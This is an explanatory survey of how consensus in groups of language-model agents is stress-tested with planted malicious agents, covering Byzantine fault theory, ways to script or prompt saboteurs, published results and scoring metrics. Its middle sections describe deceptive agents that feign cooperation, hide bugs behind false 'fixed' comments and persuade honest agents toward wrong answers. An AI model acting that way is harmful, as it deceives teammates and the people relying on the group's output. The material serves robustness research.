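# Stress-testing consensus mechanisms with simulated malicious agents in multi-agent AI systems

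## Consensus, Byzantine faults and the parts of a stress test

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads its situation, uses a tool or sends a message, and reads what comes back, until its task is done. Developers often run several agents on one problem, and the agents' outputs must then be combined into one result, such as a number, an answer, a plan or a decision to go ahead. The group's *consensus mechanism* is the procedure for reaching that result, including which agents hear from which others, how they revise their answers, and how the result becomes final. A stress test of a consensus mechanism plants agents that work against the group and measures whether the remaining agents still agree on one result and whether that result is sound.

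Around 1980, computer scientists worked out when a group of machines can agree even if some of them misbehave. Current stress tests use their vocabulary and formulas, but some of the conditions those formulas depend on fit groups of language models badly.

### Four ways to reach a joint result

In the simplest consensus mechanism, each agent proposes a number, sees what the others proposed, and proposes again until all the numbers match. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a game of this kind in which the agents have no preference about the final number, so the game tests only whether they can agree.

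Debate followed by a vote suits questions that have a correct answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answer independently. Each copy is then shown the others' answers and told to use them as advice and respond again, and the exchange repeats for a few rounds. The answers usually converged, but this isn't guaranteed, so a debate needs a rule for choosing the final answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such rules while holding the rest of the debate fixed. Four were kinds of vote, and three were thresholds of declared agreement (more than half of the agents, more than two thirds, or all of them). Votes did better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points on average, and thresholds did better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8.

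The *aggregation rule* turns the agents' separate answers into one. A plain vote counts how many agents gave each answer, while other rules choose by confidence or score. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent may adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour, and the answer with the highest average confidence then wins. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses separate evaluator agents to score every answer on five criteria. It combines the scores by a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, because a minority of extreme scores cannot move that point arbitrarily far.

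In the remaining arrangement, a manager merges the answers. OpenAI offers developers a feature in which a root agent assigns work to subagents and synthesizes the final answer from what they return. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product with a lead agent in the same role. In this arrangement, the aggregation rule is a language model, which does not have to follow a vote count.

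### Agreement, validity and liveness

An *honest agent* follows the procedure, whether or not its answers are right. A *Byzantine agent* may deviate from the procedure in any way, by error or by intent. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019) defines three goals for a yes-or-no decision. *Agreement* means that all honest agents output the same value. *Validity* means that this value was the input of some honest agent. *Termination* means that every honest agent decides in finite time. *Liveness*, the term used below, is the broader name for properties like termination.

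Each can fail while the others hold. For example, a system might have three honest agents that start with the numbers 10, 12 and 14, and one Byzantine agent.

- Agreement fails if two honest agents finish on 12 and the other on 14.
- Validity fails if all three finish on 50 because the Byzantine agent kept proposing 50. They agree perfectly, on a number that none of them brought.
- Liveness fails if they are still revising when the last permitted round ends.

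Liveness can fail without any attacker. Kaesberg and colleagues tried approval voting, in which an agent may back as many answers as it likes. The agents tended to back all of them, and 59% of the debates ended without a decision.

Validity is the hardest of the three to define, because someone has to say what a sound result is, and current tests define it differently. Berdoz and colleagues count a consensus as valid only if the honest agents hold the same number and that number was one of their own initial proposals. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, call a consensus valid whenever the honest agents hold the same number. That requires only agreement, so the rates of "valid consensus" in the two papers measure different things. Where a question has a right answer, testers usually score correctness instead. This is stricter than Khan and Vaidya's validity, which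 allows the group to adopt a wrong answer if an honest agent started with it.

### The Byzantine generals problem

In 1980 Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot outvote a faulty one among them if it sends the others conflicting information. Engineers had assumed they could. Two years later the three researchers retold the problem as a story. Lamport has explained that a puzzle about dining philosophers had won more attention than he thought it deserved, which led him to conclude that a story was the best way to get a problem noticed.

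*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) tells a story in which divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, such as attack or retreat. Some generals may be traitors. All loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

If every general's opinion reached all the others intact, a majority vote would do. The trouble is that a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. This is *equivocation*: sending different messages to different members in the same round. The loyal generals then count different votes. So the problem reduces to getting one general's message across consistently. Call the sender the commander and the receivers lieutenants. Two conditions must hold:

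1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that he sent.

Three generals cannot meet these conditions if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1, "He ordered me to retreat." If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack, by the second condition. But the commander could instead be a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order, with Lieutenant 2 reporting his truthfully. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. When the commander is the traitor, though, Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report that Lieutenant 1 was told to attack. By the same reasoning, he must obey the commander and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. A cleverer rule would not help, because the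 lieutenants can base their decisions only on the messages they receive.

Adding a fourth general makes agreement possible despite one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three versions he holds. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true copies out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay faithfully, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same conclusion, whatever the commander sent.

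The general result uses two letters that recur throughout the literature: N for the number of agents in the group and B for the number that are actually malicious. Agreement is achievable if and only if

N ≥ 3B + 1,

that is, if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious. The step from three generals to larger armies is short. Suppose some method let 3B generals withstand B traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of B of them, and they would have a method for three generals and one traitor, which cannot exist. Nor does it help to ask for less than exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound applies if the generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

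### Conditions on the bound

The bound applies when messages are private, so a sender can equivocate, and unsigned, so a general can misreport what he heard. It also assumes that every message arrives, that receivers know who sent each message and notice when one is missing, and that every general can reach every other directly. If the *communication graph*, the pattern of who can send messages to whom, has gaps, the group also needs enough separate routes between its members.

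Three generals can cope with one traitor if nobody can forge or alter a signed order. Lieutenant 2 then cannot invent a retreat, and a commander who sends two different orders has signed both. The signed procedure of Lamport and colleagues delivers a commander's order consistently however many traitors there are. A majority vote on the orders still needs a loyal majority, and Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives 2B + 1 as the number of processors that suffices with signatures. These results assume a synchronous network, one with a known limit on delays, because otherwise nobody can tell a silent traitor from a slow messenger. In a partially synchronous network, where no such limit is known in advance, the requirement returns to 3B + 1 even with signatures. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol designed for that case.

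Preventing equivocation also lowers the number of agents required. *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model* (2018) notes that 2B + 1 agents are enough when everyone hears everyone and each message reaches all agents in the same form.

| Setting (all agents linked directly) | Group size needed to withstand B malicious agents |
|---|---|
| Private, unsigned messages; synchronous network | 3B + 1 |
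| Same message to everyone; synchronous network | 2B + 1 |
| Signed messages and a majority vote; synchronous network | 2B + 1 |
| Signed messages; partially synchronous network | 3B + 1 |

The second row matters for stress tests because testers often rule out equivocation. Berdoz and colleagues do so explicitly, and the agents of Anand and Pappas broadcast one proposal per round. In such a group, all honest agents see the same list of numbers. If each honest agent took the median, they would agree after one round, and the median would lie within the range of honest proposals as long as honest agents were in the majority. So language-model agents that fail at such a game with fewer than a third of the group malicious are failing at a problem with an easy solution.

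No procedure can guarantee agreement below the bound, while a correct procedure exists once the bound is met. A given group of agents may not follow that procedure or anything as good. Anand and Pappas stress this distinction, and their prompted agents failed well inside the region where N ≥ 3B + 1. Conversely, a group that survives a test in which half its members are malicious has not refuted the theorem, which requires only that *some* strategy of the malicious agents succeed, because the testers may not have tried that strategy.

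It also helps to distinguish B from f, the number of malicious agents a mechanism is designed to tolerate. A group of ten agents could in principle withstand three malicious members, but an aggregation rule that discards only the highest and the lowest proposal protects it against just one.

### Why language models strain the picture

Unlike the loyal generals of the classical problem, honest language-model agents do not always carry out their algorithm correctly. Anthropic's engineers report that their agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts. An honest agent may miscount votes, forget its own earlier value or confidently state a falsehood. Jo and Park allow for this by letting honest agents give poor answers, provided the answers are not wildly abnormal. The line between honest and Byzantine agents is still hard to draw. The classical definition of a Byzantine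 agent includes error, so a strict reader would count every honest agent that makes mistakes in B, and the bound might then be exceeded before any attacker joined.

Wording causes another difficulty because classical protocols compare values byte by byte. If one agent writes "delay the launch until the audit is finished" and another writes "do not launch before the audit is complete", such a protocol records a disagreement. Xu and colleagues start from this mismatch. Testers can avoid it by requiring answers in a fixed format, such as a number or a letter, or by comparing meanings, but an attacker can then target the comparison method.

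Persuasion is probably the biggest departure from the theory. A traitorous general can lie about orders, but he cannot persuade a loyal general to abandon the rule for counting them. In a debate, agents are supposed to change their answers in response to each other's arguments. Du and colleagues found their agents relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. The default group in *Persuasion from Within* (2026) has three benign agents and one malicious insider, exactly the 3B + 1 agents that the theorem requires when B is one. But if the insider persuades two of the benign agents, it wins the vote three to one, even though B is still one.

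Models differ in how easily they believe a bad source. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made ten to fifteen route choices based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate but did not argue back. The reports overlapped, so contradictions could expose the liar, but nobody warned the agent. As researchers raised the rate of lying, the accuracy of the agent's choices stayed near 85% for the model Mythos 5 and fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

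### The parts of a stress test

A stress test must specify a mechanism, a task, the malicious agents and their powers, a baseline without an attack, the number of repeated runs, and a score. An experiment in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) shows how much the result depends on each of these.

The mechanism is a mixture of agents, a layered form of the manager arrangement. Three models answer, three more write new answers after seeing the first three, and a final model, the aggregator, merges the answers it receives. The task is 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator never sees the passage, so it has to rely on the other models. Withholding the passage makes this reliance easy to measure, but it also makes the group easier to deceive than one whose manager can check the text.

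A *simulated malicious agent* is an agent that testers plant and script, instruct or train to make the joint decision fail. In this case it was a model instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer and against the right one. Testers need to specify the agent's powers as carefully as its instructions, including its position and timing. Wolf and colleagues put this agent in the second layer. Xu and colleagues distinguish attackers that write without seeing the honest messages of the round from "rushing" attackers that read them first. Testers also have to say whether malicious agents can equivocate, forge identities, suppress messages or coordinate. Berdoz and colleagues exclude the first three and describe their attacker as restricted.

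A baseline is needed to measure the damage from an attack. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, with the passage split among the agents and none of them lying, the group answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. The aggregator model alone, without the passage, answered 37.9% correctly. In the most severe case they found, one deceptive agent lowered the group's accuracy by 48.5 points to 44.3%, barely better than the lone model. Both comparisons are necessary because 44.3% by itself could equally well describe a weak group under no attack.

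It is fairly common for groups of agents to perform poorly even when none of them is malicious. In another Anthropic experiment, four honest agents held different pieces of the evidence, discussed a choice between two options and voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. A tester who added a lying agent to one of the weaker groups and reported only the final accuracy would blame that agent for failures that the group would have had without it.

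Outputs vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Berdoz and colleagues ran every configuration 25 times and reported confidence intervals. Anand and Pappas ran only ten trials per setting. As they lengthened the game, the agreement rate with two malicious agents rose from 40% to 70% and then fell to 20%, which they attributed to the small number of trials.

Finally, the score has to match the attacker's goal. Wolf and colleagues report both accuracy and how often the aggregator picks the answer that the deceptive agents promoted, since a group under attack can also choose a wrong answer that those agents didn't promote. Neither figure is enough when the attacker only wants to block a decision. That attacker succeeds whenever the group runs out of rounds, so a test that leaves unfinished runs out of its score will miss these successes.

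## How malicious agents are simulated

Simulating a malicious agent involves two separate choices. The first is what the agent is allowed to do, including what it can see, which agents it can reach and whether it has accomplices. The second is how its behaviour is produced, from always sending the same number to using a model trained for the attack. A mechanism may therefore go unharmed either because a cunning agent has too few powers or because a powerful agent behaves too crudely.

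### What the agent may do

Knowing the aggregation rule gives malicious agents an advantage that is easy to overlook. Anand and Pappas gave their honest agents a filter that discards the f lowest and f highest proposals before each agent chooses its next value. They told the malicious agents to push toward the ends of the permitted range, 0 and 50, but did not tell them about the filter. The filter removes such extreme values, and the honest agents agreed almost every time, even with more malicious agents than the 3B + 1 bound allows. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could have evaded the filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

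A small example shows how much the attacker's powers matter here. Suppose seven agents use the filter with f = 2. Two are malicious, and the five honest ones hold the values 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. After filtering, each honest agent moves to the midpoint between the lowest and highest surviving values.

- If the malicious agents propose 1 and 49, the values 22, 24 and 26 survive and everyone moves to 24. The attack achieves nothing.
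- If both propose 27, the values 24, 26 and 27 survive and everyone moves to 25.5. The attackers have shifted the result, but the honest agents still agree.
- If both equivocate, sending 27 to some honest agents and 21 to the rest, the first set moves to 25.5 and the other to 22.5. The honest agents now disagree.

A tester who tried only the first attack would conclude that the filter works perfectly. The third attack only delays agreement in this example, because the gap between honest agents shrinks by at least half every round. That guarantee depends on honest agents following the midpoint rule exactly, which language models may not do. The third attack is also impossible in any test where agents can only broadcast.

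Collusion can help or hurt the attackers, depending on their goal. Anand and Pappas's malicious agents never communicated with each other. The testers coordinated them by giving some a high target and others a low one, so that the honest agents would drift apart. If the malicious agents had all pushed upward, they might have pulled every honest agent to the same high number, which the testers would have counted as a consensus. In a vote on a question with a right answer, attackers do better by backing the same wrong answer, because three of them then add three votes to it instead of one vote to each of three answers. A test with a single malicious agent cannot show either effect.

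The timing of an attacker's message matters most when there is only one round. An attacker that can't see the honest agents' votes has to guess which wrong answer they are likely to favour, whereas a "rushing" attacker can count those votes first and see where its own would change the result. Over many rounds the difference shrinks, because the messages from one round are a fair guide to those in the next. Berdoz and colleagues let their malicious agents react to earlier rounds when making proposals, and showed them all of the current proposals before the vote on whether to stop.

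A malicious agent's place in the communication graph can matter as much as its behaviour. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, moved a faulty agent between roles in two programming teams. In Camel, where a "user" agent instructs an "assistant" agent, the team solved 29.3% of the problems with a faulty assistant and 25.3% with a faulty user. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the team solved 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. The gap was wider when they corrupted two agents at once in a third system, AgentVerse. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems was 16% with only a faulty solver, 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and 2% with a faulty solver and planner.

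Theoretical analyses consider every possible placement of the malicious agents. Anand and Pappas checked by exhaustive enumeration that one of their incomplete graphs could withstand four malicious agents in any positions, provided that the honest agents used a suitable update rule. A single simulation run tests only one placement, so a tester who puts the attacker on the edge of the graph, or chooses its position at random, may never test the most damaging one.

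Giving the simulated attacker too much power can also make test results misleading. A protocol designed for a network that eventually delivers every message will fail if the attacker can permanently destroy messages, but that failure shows only that the test violated the protocol's assumptions.

### Ways to build the agent

The simplest malicious agent sends a fixed or random value, or stays silent. It takes almost no compute, behaves the same way in every trial and cannot refuse the role. The lying scout in Anthropic's route experiment was nearly this simple. Such agents test little more than whether a mechanism survives noise, because they do not react to the other agents or target weak spots.

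Replaying a weaker model's stored answers gives more realistic mistakes. The tester runs the weak model once on all the questions, saves its answers and enters them as the malicious agent's contributions. This tests every mechanism against the same plausibly written wrong answers. But the weak model is not trying to mislead, so if it gets 60% of the questions right, the simulated attacker supports the correct answer 60% of the time. Stored answers also can't reply to objections, so the method is poorly suited to debate.

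Error injection corrupts an honest agent's messages before other agents receive them. AutoInject, a tool from Huang and colleagues, intercepts the messages and has a language model replace some of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The tester sets the share of messages to corrupt, the share of each message to corrupt, and the kind of error. By default, AutoInject corrupts every message, alters a fifth of its lines and introduces semantic errors, such as a loop that starts at 1 when it should start at 0. These settings precisely control how much error is introduced, but the agent itself remains honest. If another agent complains about a mistake, it will try to fix it, and AutoInject can respond only by corrupting the next message.

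Most tests of language-model groups create a malicious agent by describing the role in a prompt and letting the model generate the behavior. Berdoz and colleagues tell the agent that it is secretly working against the others and wins if they fail to agree. In each round, it writes a private note on tactics, a number, and a public explanation that must appear cooperative. AutoTransform, Huang and colleagues' second tool, writes such roles automatically. A language model identifies an honest agent's task from its profile, lists ways to do that task wrongly without being noticed, and rewrites the profile to include them.

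A prompted agent can argue, adapt and hide what it has done. In one case, a programmer agent left a bug in place and added a comment saying the bug had been corrected, and the other agents accepted the code. Huang and colleagues report that this kind of comment misled all six systems they studied.

The drawback is that researchers can't control how well the model plays its malicious role. When the same researchers asked GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code, the agents averaged 1.56%. When asked for 40%, they averaged 9.49%, with individual results from zero to 90%. Some dropped the role as the conversation grew longer and corrected their errors when other agents told them to. Others produced no errors, apparently because they also had to be stealthy. The stronger GPT-4o was much better at sabotage. Teams built on it lost 18.2 points to AutoTransform, compared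 with 11.4 for teams built on GPT-3.5.

A weak model in the malicious role can make a mechanism look robust. A model trained for safety might also refuse the role or soften it, in which case the agent is effectively honest and the true number of malicious agents, B, is smaller than the testers report. Berdoz et al. and Anand and Pappas both present the attack as a game, which probably makes refusal less likely. It is safer to log what the malicious agents sent and to report how often they attacked alongside how often the group survived.

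Prompted agents also tend to follow one plan. Anand and Pappas asked their malicious agents to propose a value near an extreme "while looking like a normal proposal". These demands conflict once the honest agents have settled near the middle, and the malicious agents went to the extremes. Berdoz and colleagues list their use of a single malicious strategy as a limitation.

The strongest kind is the *adaptive adversary*, a simulated malicious agent that the tester designs or optimises with knowledge of the mechanism under attack. If votes are weighted by confidence, it can report high confidence in a wrong answer. If the rule favours answers that resemble the others, it can search for a wording that scores as similar but carries the wrong content. For debates, testers can train a model by rewarding it whenever the group adopts its answer. Optimising an attack requires a mechanism that the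 attacker can query many times and a score to maximise, and the resulting attack exploits weaknesses nobody thought to write into a prompt. This takes more resources, and the attack may be so specialised that it fails once the tester changes the model or the rule. Finding no attack doesn't prove that the mechanism is sound, because the search may have been too short.

### One faulty agent in six systems

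Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of team structures under attack. Their study, first posted in 2024, uses models that are now old, GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4o (2024). They sorted six existing systems into three structures. In a linear team, work passes down a chain, as in MetaGPT, which has five agents, and Self-collaboration, which has an analyst, a coder and a tester. In a flat team, every agent exchanges messages with every other, as in Camel and in SPP, where one model plays several personas. In a hierarchical team, one agent sits above others that also talk among themselves, as in AgentVerse and in MAD, where two debaters argue before a judge. Few of these systems vote. In most of them, the last agent in line produces the result, so the study measures the quality of the joint answer rather than agreement.

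The four tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot responses from which to pick the better one. The researchers corrupted one agent at a time and did not warn the others. The corrupted agent was always one that did the work itself, such as the coder or a debater. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Average score | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
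|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Mean drop | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the mean drops as 5.5%, 10.5% and 23.7%, but these are points on the 100-point scale, averaged over both models and both methods. Its conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, which match the relative losses of the GPT-3.5 teams alone. Losses also varied widely around the averages, with linear teams losing about 17 points with GPT-3.5 under either method and 37 with GPT-4o under AutoTransform.

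Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams, and attribute their resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. That explanation seems right, but it depends on redundancy as much as hierarchy. Only the faulty coder wrote code in the linear teams, whereas MAD had a second, honest debater answering the same question and a judge that was always honest. The researchers' own experiments with a faulty planner suggest that a hierarchy does far worse when the faulty agent is higher up. The sample is also small, with two systems per structure. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, so the linear and flat results on the other three tasks come from one system each. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B, hierarchical teams again lost least, but under AutoInject flat teams lost more than linear ones (40.2 points against 35.1).

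The task affected the results about as much as the structure did. One faulty agent lowered scores by 22.6 points on programming, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on judging responses and 4.7 on translation. With GPT-4o, teams with no faulty agent averaged 65.8 across the tasks, and a single agent averaged 60.5. Teams with one faulty member averaged 50.3 or 57.2, depending on the method, and so did worse than a single agent in both cases.

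A few teams improved under attack. MAD with GPT-3.5 gained up to 12.1% in judging responses when AutoInject corrupted a debater. In one programming example from Camel, an injected error led another agent to ask for corrections, and the revision also removed an older bug that the agents had missed. Adding more errors to each corrupted message may also make a test easier for the team. When a fifth of the messages were corrupted, raising the share of bad lines in each from 40% to 60% increased MetaGPT's programming score from 46.3 to 50.6, because the other agents noticed the blatant errors and demanded repairs.

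The researchers then tested two defences. The Challenger adds to every agent's profile permission to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it before delivery. On the programming task, Self-collaboration scored 76.2 without faults and 43.3 under AutoTransform. The Challenger raised the latter score to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4 and the two together to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss, the figure that the paper highlights. Under AutoInject, the two together raised the score from 40.9 to 73.8, recovering 93% of the loss. These figures describe one system on one task, with saboteurs not adapted to the defences. They also assume an honest Inspector. A malicious agent would have the most power in that role because it could rewrite every message in the group.

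### Systematic attacks on conventional consensus software

Engineers who build consensus software for databases and blockchains also have to invent attackers, and they have done so more systematically. In *Twins*, Bano, Sonnino and colleagues (2020) describe a tool built at Facebook for DiemBFT, the consensus software behind the company's planned payment system. They worried that developers who script attacks by hand will mostly think of attacks they designed the system to survive. Twins instead runs two copies of the same correct node under one identity, with the same signing keys, and controls which messages reach which copy.

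Each copy behaves correctly, but together they act like one misbehaving node. If both copies act as leader in the same round, each proposes its own block of transactions, which looks to the rest of the network like one leader equivocating. If one copy votes while cut off from the other, the second may vote differently, which looks like a node voting twice. If a copy returns after missing several rounds, it looks like a node that has lost the record of its commitments.

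The tool then enumerates scenarios. With four nodes, one of which has a twin, five copies are running, and there are 15 ways to divide them into two groups that cannot exchange messages. A scenario assigns one division to each of seven rounds, which gives 15⁷, or about 171 million, scenarios. Twins can run 44 million of these in a day. Bano and colleagues ran that many, chosen at random, and found no case in which honest nodes committed conflicting decisions.

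To check that Twins could find faults, the researchers planted bugs in the software. One bug lowered the number of votes needed for a decision from three to two. When the five copies were split into groups of two and three, both groups could reach a decision, and they committed different blocks. Twins exposed this within 20 seconds. The researchers also applied the method to Fast-HotStuff, a newly proposed protocol, and found a previously unknown way to make four nodes disagree within eleven rounds. Zyzzyva, a well-known protocol from 2007, had a flaw that went unnoticed for eleven years. The researchers showed by hand that a Twins scenario with four nodes and two changes of leader reproduces it.

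Because each twin runs correct code, it sends only messages that follow from what it has received. *Randomized Testing of Byzantine Fault Tolerant Algorithms* (Winter, Buse and colleagues, 2023) presents ByzzFuzz, a tool that produces some of the messages that twins cannot. It picks a faulty node, a few rounds and a random set of recipients, then makes a small change to what the node sends them in those rounds, such as raising a sequence number by one or repeating an old proposal. It can also cut network links in chosen rounds.

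Small changes to messages worked best. In the production software of the Ripple payment network, ByzzFuzz found an unknown bug by sending a confirmation whose sequence number was one too high. The receiving node accepted the impossible record as its latest confirmed state. When the node actually reached that number, its consistency check failed and it stopped taking part. With a random large number, the bug could have stayed hidden for an arbitrarily long time, and a twin could not have sent a future number. Ripple's developers confirmed and fixed the bug. In a simple implementation of PBFT, a classic protocol from 1999, arbitrary corruption produced malformed messages that only crashed nodes, while small changes that kept messages well-formed led honest nodes to commit different values.

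Winter and colleagues also ran into the problem of excessive power. Their tests of Tendermint, another blockchain protocol, often ended without a decision. Its developers pointed out that Tendermint assumes the network eventually delivers messages, whereas the tool had discarded them permanently. The researchers therefore reported these runs only as potential violations.

Such tools are difficult to compare when each works on different software. *A Benchmark Framework for Byzantine Fault Tolerance Testing Algorithms* (Louro Neto and Kulahcioglu Ozkan) introduces ByzzBench, which runs different testing methods on the same protocol implementations. In a first trial on a version of PBFT with known bugs, naive random testing found no violations in 1,000 runs. ByzzFuzz also found none when it only cut network links, but it found violations in 7.1% of runs with one round of altered messages and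 in 11.6% with two.

In *From Bracha to Coded MBRB*, Wang, Kullberg and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for delivering one sender's message reliably to a whole network. The simulated faults included silent nodes, random message losses and a sender, modelled on Twins, that sent different messages to different nodes. They found no conflicting deliveries in 92,190 runs, but note that the testing was not exhaustive.

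A single prompted role offers nothing comparable to the 171 million scenarios. Berdoz and colleagues ran each configuration 25 times, always with the same malicious instructions. Repeating the runs gives a more precise estimate of how the group copes with those instructions, but does not show what share of possible attacks they represent. Nobody can list every argument that an agent might make, and each scenario would need repeated runs. A debate between language models also takes far longer than a Twins scenario, which runs in about 0.3 seconds with four nodes and seven rounds.

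Parts of the approach should still carry over. A tester could run two honest copies of a language-model agent under one name and have each half of the group receive messages from only one copy. That would produce equivocation without a malicious prompt, so no model could refuse the role or play it badly. If agents exchange numbers or multiple-choice answers, the tester could also enumerate the malicious agent's possible messages round by round, at least for small groups and short games. AutoInject already alters messages in transit, as ByzzFuzz does, and could vary the round and recipients it targets.

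## Measuring tolerance of malicious agents

After running the group many times with malicious agents, the tester has to summarize the results in a few metrics. Every common metric leaves something out, so the choice of metrics can determine whether a mechanism appears to pass.

### Outcome rates

The simplest metrics sort runs by how they ended. For R runs,

valid-consensus rate = runs that end in valid consensus / R.

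The invalid-consensus and no-consensus rates are the counts of those outcomes divided by the same R, so the three rates add up to 1. Berdoz and colleagues record no consensus when fewer than two thirds of all agents vote to stop within 50 rounds. If the group stops but the result isn't valid, they record an invalid consensus. Anand and Pappas's game has no such vote and lasts a fixed number of rounds. They use "invalid consensus" to mean that the honest agents hold different numbers at the end.

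The table below applies both sets of definitions to three honest agents that started with 10, 12 and 14.

| How the run ends | Berdoz and colleagues | Anand and Pappas |
|---|---|---|
| All on 12; the group votes to stop | Valid | Valid |
| All on 50; the group votes to stop | Invalid | Valid |
| Two on 12, one on 14; the group votes to stop | Invalid | Invalid |
| Two on 12, one on 14 when time runs out | No consensus | Invalid |
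| All on 12 when time runs out, with too few votes to stop | No consensus | Valid |

The last row matters under attack because the malicious agents also vote on whether to stop. With eight honest agents and four malicious ones that never vote to stop, the game ends early only if every honest agent votes to stop. A high no-consensus rate therefore doesn't show whether the honest agents disagreed or whether they agreed but couldn't end the game. A single "success rate" is even less informative because it combines groups that reached no decision with groups that reached a corrupted one.

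### Accuracy, and whose answers count

For questions with right answers, testers usually report accuracy. With Q questions and H honest agents,

honest-agent accuracy = correct final answers from honest agents / (Q × H).

Vote accuracy is the share of questions on which the group's combined answer is right. It can differ from honest-agent accuracy, the share of honest agents' individual answers that are right. Suppose three honest agents answer three questions. If two of the three are right on each question, honest-agent accuracy is 67% and a majority vote gets every question right. If all three are right on two questions and wrong on the third, both figures are 67%. Discussion tends to move a group from the first pattern toward the second because agents converge on the same answers, so vote accuracy can fall while honest-agent accuracy stays the same.

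Testers also disagree about whose votes to count. *Persuasion from Within* bases its score on the majority vote of the honest agents alone. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also counts the adversary's answer. If one of two honest agents adopts the adversary's wrong answer, that answer wins two to one when the adversary's vote is included, but only ties when it is excluded. Including the adversary measures what a user would receive, since a deployed system cannot identify which votes to discard. Counting only honest agents is better for diagnosing how the attack affected them, so it makes sense to report both.

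A third metric subtracts accuracy before communication from accuracy after it. Zheng and colleagues call this the Byzantine fault tolerance improvement:

improvement = final agent accuracy − initial agent accuracy.

They average over all the agents, including the malicious ones, and this makes the figure hard to interpret. If A_H is the accuracy of the H honest agents and A_M that of the B malicious agents, the average over the whole group is

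A_all = (H × A_H + B × A_M) / N.

When the malicious agents are always wrong, A_M is zero and any change in the honest agents' accuracy is multiplied by H/N in the overall average. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave problems from a mathematics competition to four honest agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and three malicious ones. The honest agents got every problem right before they communicated, but the average over all seven was only 57.1%, or four sevenths. After confidence-weighted voting, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 10%, a loss of 90 points, but the reported "improvement" was −51.4. A mechanism that protected the honest agents perfectly would still have scored 57.1%, which looks mediocre to a reader who doesn't know that this is the maximum.

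The average can also overstate a mechanism's tolerance, because malicious agents that end up answering correctly raise A_M and therefore the score. Zheng and colleagues' largest improvement, from 14.29% to 100%, is averaged over seven agents, six of them malicious, so nearly all of the gain comes from supposed attackers answering correctly.

Even an average over honest agents can hide gains in one group and losses in another. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, again with confidence-weighted voting, the accuracy of weak honest agents rose from 25% to 58% while that of strong honest agents fell from 79% to 48%. The two groups had moved toward each other's answers. These changes are visible because Lee and colleagues report weak and strong agents separately.

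Final minus initial accuracy is also the wrong measure of the damage from an attack. If discussion raises a group's accuracy from 60% to 80% without an attack, but only from 60% to 65% under attack, the attack lowered final accuracy by 15 points even though accuracy still improved. Amayuelas and colleagues compare the majority votes in the first and last rounds. The first vote already includes the adversary's wrong answer, so the difference also omits any harm that answer did before persuasion began.

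Their other, more useful metric is the share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary, which they compare between the first and last rounds. Falling accuracy together with rising agreement suggests persuasion. But with GPT-4o on a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6 points while agreement with the adversary fell by 10. The adversary seems to have done some harm there without persuading any of the other agents, and accuracy alone would not have distinguished this from persuasion.

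### Attack success and detection

The attack success rate looks at the same runs from the attacker's side:

attack success rate = runs in which the attacker achieves its goal / R.

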